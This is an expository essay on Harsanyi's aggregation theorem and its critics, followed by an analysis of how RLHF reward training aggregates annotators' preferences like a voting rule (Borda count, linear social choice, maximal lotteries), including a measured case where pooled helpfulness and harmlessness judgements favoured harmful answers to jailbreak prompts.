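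1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails gives both of them 0. In the other, heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b. Ann's expected utility is a/2 in both tosses and Bob's is b/2, so both people are indifferent. By Pareto indifference, the group is too.
2. The group satisfies the axioms, so the two tosses have the same expected group utility: ½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b). Therefore W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b), and the interaction between Ann's utility and Bob's is zero.
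3. Compare the certain outcome (a, 0) with a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. Ann's expected utility is a in both cases and Bob's is 0, so the group is indifferent and W(a, 0) = a·W(1, 0). By the same argument, W(0, b) = b·W(0, 1).

The result is the weighted sum W(a, b) = W(1, 0)·a + W(0, 1)·b. Ann's weight, W(1, 0), is the group's utility for giving her the best outcome and Bob the worst.

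Step 1 is additive independence, applied to people instead of qualities. In Harsanyi's argument, it follows from Pareto indifference, because neither Ann's expected utility nor Bob's depends on how their results are paired. A person who judges several qualities may well reject the condition.

The proof assumes that any result for Ann can occur together with any result for Bob. Harsanyi relied on this too, but didn't state it until 1992. Later proofs avoid the assumption by using linear algebra, but without it the weights may not be unique.

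### Choosing the weights

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 10 and dividing her weight by 10 leaves the group's ranking unchanged, so equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utilities are on a common scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore add a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Everyone then has the same utility function and the same weight.

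Harsanyi had sketched another argument for equal weights in 1953. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of the group, with that person's preferences. If the observer satisfies the axioms, the value of an outcome is the average of the members' utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, object that it is unclear who is making the judgement once the observer has set aside all their own preferences.

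### What the sum leaves out

Suppose a benefit is worth 1 to each of two people, A and B. The table compares three policies by each person's expected utility and by the sum and product of those two utilities.

| Policy | A | B | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the benefit to A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin to decide who benefits | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ |
| Toss a coin to decide whether both benefit or neither does | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ |

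The sum ranks all three policies equally. Someone who cares about equality of results may prefer the last policy, because it never leaves one person better off than the other. But A and B are each indifferent between the two coin tosses, so this preference violates Pareto indifference. Harsanyi thought that people who found the sum too inegalitarian should reject Pareto indifference and keep the axioms of rational choice.

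In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used the other comparison, between the gift to A and the toss for a single benefit, to challenge the axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate it with one kidney and two patients, A and B, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Giving the kidney to A is as good as giving it to B. Independence then implies that giving it to A for certain is as good as tossing a coin to decide who gets it. Yet many people think the toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

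This judgement is compatible with Pareto indifference, because A prefers the gift and B prefers the toss, but it conflicts with the independence axiom for the group's preferences. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) gives an example from a trial in which the judge shared Diamond's view. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, because their rights were equal and a lottery guards against partiality.

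### Harsanyi's defence

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that chance already decides who is healthy or talented, through accidents of birth and life history. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If random allocation were valuable in itself, a government might have reason to reassign people's genes by lottery, and few people would consider that an improvement.

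A related objection is that the tossing would never end. Once A wins the toss, the choice is again between giving the kidney to A and tossing a coin, so any reason for the first toss should also be a reason for another.

Epstein and Segal answer that the situation has changed, because B has now had a fair chance. Likewise, they say that if nature has already given everyone a fair chance in the distribution of genes, a second lottery adds nothing and may do harm. They also argue against adding up utilities. If surgeons could exchange a failed organ for a healthy one from a randomly chosen person, without cost or risk, total utility would be the same whether or not they forced the exchange, so a utilitarian would be indifferent. That seems worse than anything Diamond's view implies. But Epstein and Segal's model doesn't specify when a fair chance has to occur, so it can't be used to decide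 whether the two kidney patients have already had theirs.

### Counting unfairness as a harm

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to accept Diamond's judgement and still add up utilities. Missing out after a fair toss is a different outcome from missing out without a chance, and it may be better for the person who misses out. If being denied a chance lowers B's utility by 0.2, the gift has a total of 0.8 and the toss a total of 1, so the toss is better. Independence still holds because the two policies no longer share an outcome.

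Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but doubt that one can always redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. One difficulty is that the proof needs lotteries over every outcome, including lotteries that give an outcome for certain. "B lost a fair toss" can't be certain in advance, since B would then have had no chance of winning. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend free recombination of outcomes by arguing that ethical theory can consider situations that are merely logically possible, but a fair toss that B is certain to lose is logically impossible.

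Broome's proposal also requires unfairness to be bad for B, even if B never learns that there was a kidney. If unfairness is bad without being bad for anyone, two policies can be equally good for each person and still differ in value, so Pareto indifference fails instead.

### Giving up independence for the group

Epstein and Segal keep expected utility for individuals but replace the group's independence axiom with two other conditions. Suppose the group is indifferent between two lotteries. By mixture symmetry, which is weaker than independence, it is also indifferent between a gamble that gives them chances of ⅓ and ⅔ and one that gives them ⅔ and ⅓. By randomisation preference, which contradicts independence, an even-chance toss between them is strictly better than either if some people prefer one and some the other. Together with continuity and the stronger Pareto condition, these imply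 a group utility of the form

W = ΣΣ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σ bᵢuᵢ

where each uᵢ is now a person's expected utility. The products are interactions between people. The simplest case is the product in the table above, which gives the toss ¼ and the gift 0.

Another of their examples shows that such a group has to remember what might have happened. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. If the group maximises the product of expected utilities, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person then has an expected utility of 5 + 2 = 7, so the product is 49.

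Suppose person 1 wins the health. If the group now applies the same product to what remains, splitting the money gives 12 × 2 = 24, while giving it all to person 2 gives 10 × 3 = 30, so the group would abandon its plan. To keep the plan, it must switch to u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which gives person 1 extra weight because they would have done badly had the coin landed the other way. Epstein and Segal regard this switch as respect for a fair procedure. Someone who thinks only the remaining possibilities should matter will see it as a reason to keep independence.

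The new formula doesn't account for inequality of results. It depends only on each person's expected utility, so it still ranks a coin toss between helping both people and helping neither as equal to a coin toss that decides which one to help.

Bradley and Stefánsson also consider giving up expected utility for individuals. A patient might then value a 50% chance of a kidney at more than half the value of a kidney. If a kidney is worth 1 to each of two patients and the chance is worth 0.6, tossing a coin for it is worth 1.2 in total and giving it to one of them outright is worth 1. The group can then add up the value of each person's prospects and still prefer the toss. They find that few combinations of attitudes to risk and inequality plausibly support Diamond's judgement, and that theories that treat chances as goods in themselves do best.

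### A sum of what?

Even someone who accepts every assumption may deny that the theorem supports utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem come from preferences among lotteries, and the axioms don't require them to be proportional to well-being. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection, and John Weymark formalised it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) quote Sen calling the result "primarily a representation theorem".

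Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show the gap by making utility a curved function of well-being. Suppose, for example, that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, and compare an outcome in which two people have 10 and 0 with one in which both have 5. Total well-being is 10 in both outcomes. Total utility is √10 ≈ 3.16 in the unequal outcome and 2√5 ≈ 4.47 in the equal one, so the group prefers the equal outcome. All of Harsanyi's assumptions hold, but the group is prioritarian, meaning that it gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

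The theorem still implies that a group accepting its assumptions and impartiality must treat inequality between people as each person should treat risk, because the same curve governs both. With square roots, an even chance of 10 or 0 is as good for one person as a certain 2.5, and an outcome that gives two people 10 and 0 is as good as one that gives both 2.5.

Utilitarianism would follow if people should be neutral about risks to their well-being, a claim Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. This hypothesis seems implausible at first, because it implies that getting 5 units of well-being for sure is no better than an even chance of 10 or nothing.

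Harsanyi seems to have missed the force of Sen's objection. He wrote that using these utilities to represent people's interests while refusing to call them welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends him by arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one. "Twice as well off" may be as unclear as calling one box "twice the size" of another, which could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Choosing the scale that lotteries provide would then settle what "well-being" means, and Harsanyi would not have missed any separate fact about it.

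Other scales are possible, but several assume additivity themselves. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe one that measures a large benefit to one person by how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match it, which assumes that well-being adds up across people. Another compares years of life in different states of health, which assumes that well-being adds up over time. A third measures achievement by the amount of pleasure that would compensate for its absence, which assumes that achievement and pleasure don't interact.

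In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had correctly identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think their reply was enough to answer the objection. Greaves's defence is persuasive if people have no independent idea of how large a gain in well-being is, but Sen thought that introspection gives them one.

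### When people disagree about the odds

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato consider this a more serious limit than Sen's objection, because it affects any use of the theorem, including those unrelated to utilitarianism.

Suppose a project gives A a utility of 1 if interest rates rise and gives B a utility of 1 if they fall. The alternative gives each a utility of 0.6 for certain. A is 90% sure rates will rise, and B is 90% sure they will fall. Each expects 0.9 from the project, so both prefer it. But the project yields a total of 1 whether rates rise or fall, while the alternative yields 1.2. A group that adds up utilities with equal weights would therefore choose the alternative whatever probabilities it used, even though both members prefer the project.

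## How reward training counts votes

Harsanyi's theorem adds up people's utilities, but the comparisons used in RLHF contain no utilities and don't identify the people who made them. Training still has to turn many people's choices into one score per answer, so it acts as a voting rule even if the developer never picked one.

### Totals of wins

Under the Bradley–Terry model, answer a beats answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is an answer's score. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Suppose people compare every pair of answers equally often, and let p(a, b) be the share of those comparisons that a wins. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which means that

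Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b), summed over every other answer b.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the actual number. The choices therefore affect the scores only through each answer's total wins, regardless of which rivals it beat or who preferred it. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answers with the most wins get the highest scores.

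Ranking by total wins is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point, or win, for every candidate ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It still holds if training penalises large scores.

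### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the totals override a majority. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third. The last column gives the predictions of the Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
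|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red has 5 + 2 = 7 wins, blue has 3 + 3 = 6 and green has 2. The fitted scores are 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. They match all three win totals but none of the pairwise win rates. Red ranks first, although three of the five people put blue first.

Including green as an option changes the winner from blue to red, even though green has no chance of winning. The two people who prefer red to blue rank green second, so each gives red two more points than blue. The three who prefer blue to red rank green last, so each gives blue only one more point than red. Red therefore leads by 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1 point. Without green, each person's preference counts once and blue wins by three votes to two.

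The three people who prefer blue could also win by lying. If they claim to rank blue first, green second and red third, blue still has 6 wins, but green now has 5 and red 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have an incentive to lie like this whenever training follows the Borda count.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on 2,048 artificial comparisons drawn from these preferences. After ordinary RLHF, the model answered "red" almost every time. When they repeated the experiment without green, it answered "blue" almost every time. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model would make the result less extreme, but would also preserve more of the original model's preferences.

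### Ranks instead of utilities

The Borda count is a sum over people, but it adds up ranks. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's utility for an answer with the share of answers that person likes less. An answer that someone ranks last therefore gets the same number of points from that person whether it ruins their life or mildly annoys them.

They illustrate the difference with a chatbot that helps students apply to university. The Pell Grant is a US grant for students from low-income families, and most of the chatbot's users are too well off to qualify. Suppose that information about the grant has a utility of 10 for each of the 20% who need it and −1 for each of the other 80%, whose time it wastes. The average utility of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so a reward model trained on them will also favour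 leaving it out.

The two rules can disagree even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility. In another of their examples, answer a has utility 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, b has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and c has utility 2 for everyone. The 10% who get only 1 from b are among the 40% who get 0 from a.

| Answer | Average utility | Share preferring it to each rival | Total of shares |
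|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 60% over b, 60% over c | 1.2 |
| b | 2.8 | 40% over a, 90% over c | 1.3 |
| c | 2 | 40% over a, 10% over b | 0.5 |

Answer a has the highest average utility and beats both rivals, but b has more wins because it beats c so easily.

No method of fitting scores can recover average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose everyone values answer A at 0, while half the people value answer B at 3 and the other half value it at −1. B's average is then 1. If the two halves instead valued B at 1 and −3, its average would be −1. People would make the same choices in both cases, so any method that uses only those choices must rank A and B the same way in both and be wrong in one.

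Reward training ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each, and if that distribution satisfies a mild condition that normal and uniform noise both meet. Careless mistakes might meet these requirements, but disagreement about the grant does not, because people disagree far more about its value than about most other advice.

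Ignoring the strength of preferences also has an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If annotators could report any utility, one person could outweigh thousands by claiming a large enough number, whereas ranks limit each person's contribution.

### When rewards must be linear

A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so training can't set each answer's score separately. Instead, the model usually computes the score as a weighted sum of activations. Ge, Halpern and colleagues study voting under this restriction in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) and call it linear social choice. Each answer has known qualities x, each person ranks answers by their own weighted sum of those qualities, and training must find one set of weights θ that gives every answer the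 reward θ·x. The difficulty here is combining several people's weights, though even a single judge's linear reward can leave some good answers with no chance of winning.

They test voting rules against two axioms:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some set of weights ranks every pair of answers as the majority does, the rewards must follow that ranking.

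With unrestricted scores, Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies the first axiom, because an answer that everyone prefers to another gets more points from each person. It still violates the second axiom. In the colour example, majorities favour blue over red and red over green, but red gets the highest score.

When rewards must be linear, Pareto optimality fails too. Ge and colleagues prove that both axioms then fail for every convex loss that penalises disagreement in the usual way, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Their proof uses three pairs of nearly identical answers. In the version below, which adds specific numbers, a 60% majority gives the two qualities weights of 1 and 3, while the other 40% give them −1 and 0.

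| Answer | Qualities | Value to majority | Value to minority | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the fitted reward for c′ is lower. This happens in three steps:

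1. Start with only a, b and c. The majority prefers a to b and b to c, and the minority prefers the reverse, so each pair splits 60–40. The best fit spaces the three rewards evenly.
2. The first quality is 2, 1 and 0 for these answers, which is already evenly spaced. The best fit therefore puts all its weight on the first quality and none on the second. The majority actually cares three times as much about the second, but its ranking of a, b and c doesn't reveal this.
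3. Add the near-copies. They leave the comparisons between the groups almost unchanged, so the weights move only to about 0.22 and 0.09. Since c′ has slightly less of the first quality than c, it gets a lower reward.

Only one of the fifteen pairs, c′ and c, is unanimous. These two answers are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss. Changing the weights enough to correct their order would worsen the fit to the fourteen disputed pairs. The result also violates the second axiom, because the majority's weights of 1 and 3 would have ranked every pair as the majority does.

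Ge and colleagues show that penalising the reward only for disagreeing with the majority on a pair, whatever the majority's size, restores majority consistency. They also show that no linear rule based only on which side has the majority can satisfy Pareto optimality, because such a rule doesn't distinguish a unanimous preference from a bare majority.

The paper then gives a rule that satisfies both axioms. It counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest count. A computer can do this efficiently, but developers would have to replace the loss they already use. They would also need the majority's choice on every pair and a list of unanimous preferences, which they would have to estimate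 from a small number of comparisons per person.

### More flexible rewards and better data

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) ask whether developers could keep the usual kind of loss and change something else. They show that making the reward more flexible is not enough in general. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct sets of answers for which both axioms fail. For networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, they construct sets for which Pareto optimality fails, with suitable limits on the size of the weights. A larger model may handle a particular set of answers correctly, but it will fail on another.

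Changing the data works better. The comparison between c′ and c has little influence because the vector of differences between their qualities is short and most other comparisons point in different directions. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared answers point in all directions equally often and have the same length. Uniform directions are not enough if the lengths vary. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions or collecting more of them, but they don't prove that this reweighting works for real, finite datasets.

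Majority consistency still fails with this ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this axiom is always desirable. If 51% of people want one set of weights and 49% want another, the axiom requires the reward to use the first set alone, but a developer might reasonably prefer a compromise.

The failure of Pareto optimality may matter little for large groups of annotators, who rarely all agree. It matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a judge applies each one separately. The reward could then be higher for the less helpful and more harmful of two answers.

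Better representations can't remove genuine disagreement either. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. A score difference of ln 2 would predict each share. The three differences would then add up to 3 ln 2, but score differences around a loop always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

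In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from treating different answers as identical, and it shrinks as the representation becomes more detailed. The second comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit, and more detail can increase it by revealing preference loops that a coarser representation had hidden. Their lower bounds on the two parts move in opposite directions as detail increases.

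They conclude that an intermediate level of detail can be best. That doesn't follow if the detailed representation keeps every distinction in the coarser one, because it then allows every reward that the coarser one does. With unlimited data and a perfect, unrestricted fit, adding detail can't raise the total error. Extra detail can still make a reward model worse in practice, but only because of something like limited data or restrictions on the scores, not the loops alone.

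### Voting without a score

If preferences form a loop, one can stop looking for scores and choose answers at random with carefully chosen probabilities. A maximal lottery does this. Let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A set of probabilities π is a maximal lottery if

Σ π(a) M(a, b) π′(b) ≥ 0 for every other set of probabilities π′, summed over all a and b.

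This means no other lottery beats π on average when people compare an answer drawn from each. If one answer beats every rival by majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the colour example, it chooses blue with or without green. If three answers form a loop with equal majorities, it chooses each one a third of the time.

The rule still adds up people's votes, but it keeps a separate total for every pair of answers, whereas Bradley–Terry fitting reduces the data to one total per answer. So the rule can represent loops, and it can ignore green when comparing red with blue. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem sets out conditions that no ordinary voting rule can meet. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, this is the only rule of its kind that meets a probabilistic version of those conditions.

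A developer can train a language model towards a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-workers introduced in 2023. It treats training as a game between two models, each trained to write an answer that a randomly chosen person would prefer to the other's. In equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing how it answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random.

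Another copy of Gemma 2 2B, trained with a related method, answered "blue" almost every time with either set of colours. When the preferences formed a loop, it gave each colour about a third of the time. The model trained with RLHF settled on green in the same test, although the preferences did not favour it. These experiments used only artificial preferences about colours, so they confirm the theory but do not show how much it matters for real answers.

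*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how maximal lotteries have drawbacks of their own. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, the lottery always gives that answer and never the one the other 49.9% prefer. A tiny change in the population can reverse the outcome. RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the original model has the same problem. Maximal lotteries can also violate monotonicity, meaning that an answer may become less likely when someone ranks it higher.

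One could avoid the first problem by picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite answer, so that each group's favourite is chosen in proportion to the group's size. But pairwise comparisons don't always reveal how large the groups are. If one person ranks three answers a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if the rankings are b, a, c and c, a, b, even though a is one person's favourite in the first case and nobody's in the second.

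Kim and colleagues instead work out which group sizes are compatible with the comparisons, then choose answer probabilities that guarantee each group's favourite at least some fraction of that group's share. An adjustable setting moves the result towards the answer that beats every other, if there is one. Strict proportionality can be unsafe. If 5% of people most prefer instructions for a dangerous act, the model would have to give those instructions 5% of the time.

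### When safety concerns are outvoted

None of these papers measures how often reward training on real preferences reverses a unanimous preference or picks an answer that the majority rejects. Dong and colleagues come closest to measuring the general problem. In their tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot conversations, the part of the error that no scores could remove grew as the representation became more detailed. This suggests that real preferences don't fit a single set of scores perfectly, but a developer can't infer from this how often the top answer would change.

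The most relevant evidence on safety comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people compared some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each kind of judgement separately and on both together, without labels showing which standard applied. They then tested whether each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get past a model's safety training.

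| Judgements used in training | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When the judgements were pooled, helpfulness outweighed harmlessness in a quarter of the cases. For the last row, the reward model learned a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the team judged the answer by the bottom 1% of that range. An answer that is very good by one standard and very bad by the other has a wide range, so this method lowers its score. Judging by the average of the range didn't help, as helpfulness then outweighed harmlessness in 32.1% of cases.

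The test exaggerates the conflict in the original data, where a reward model could usually infer from the prompt which standard applied, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the opposite standard. The conflict also comes from two different instructions rather than from disagreement between groups of people. The test shows that pooling can override a safety judgement, but not how often it overrides the judgements of a minority of annotators.

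None of the rules that follow the majority guarantee protection for a minority with a serious safety concern. Suppose 20% of users have a medical condition that makes some advice dangerous, and the other 80% find that advice slightly more convenient than a safer alternative. In a direct vote, the dangerous advice wins 80% to 20%. Maximal lotteries would also choose it if these were the only two answers.

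The Borda count can sometimes do better, for the same reason that it chose red over blue. Suppose there are ten answers, and the 80% rank the dangerous advice one place above the safe advice, while the 20% rank the safe advice first and the dangerous advice last, nine places apart. The safe advice leads by an average of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 point per person. The minority can show how strongly it objects by ranking the other eight answers between the two, which a majority vote on the pair would not count. So a rule that satisfies majority consistency is not necessarily safer for minorities than ordinary reward training.

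This protection depends on which other answers the developer includes, and it disappears if there are only two answers. Cautious scoring is more direct, but it could let a few annotators block harmless answers they dislike. A developer who wants to protect people at particular risk would do better to record who made each judgement, ask about safety separately from general preference, and decide in advance which objections a majority may not override.
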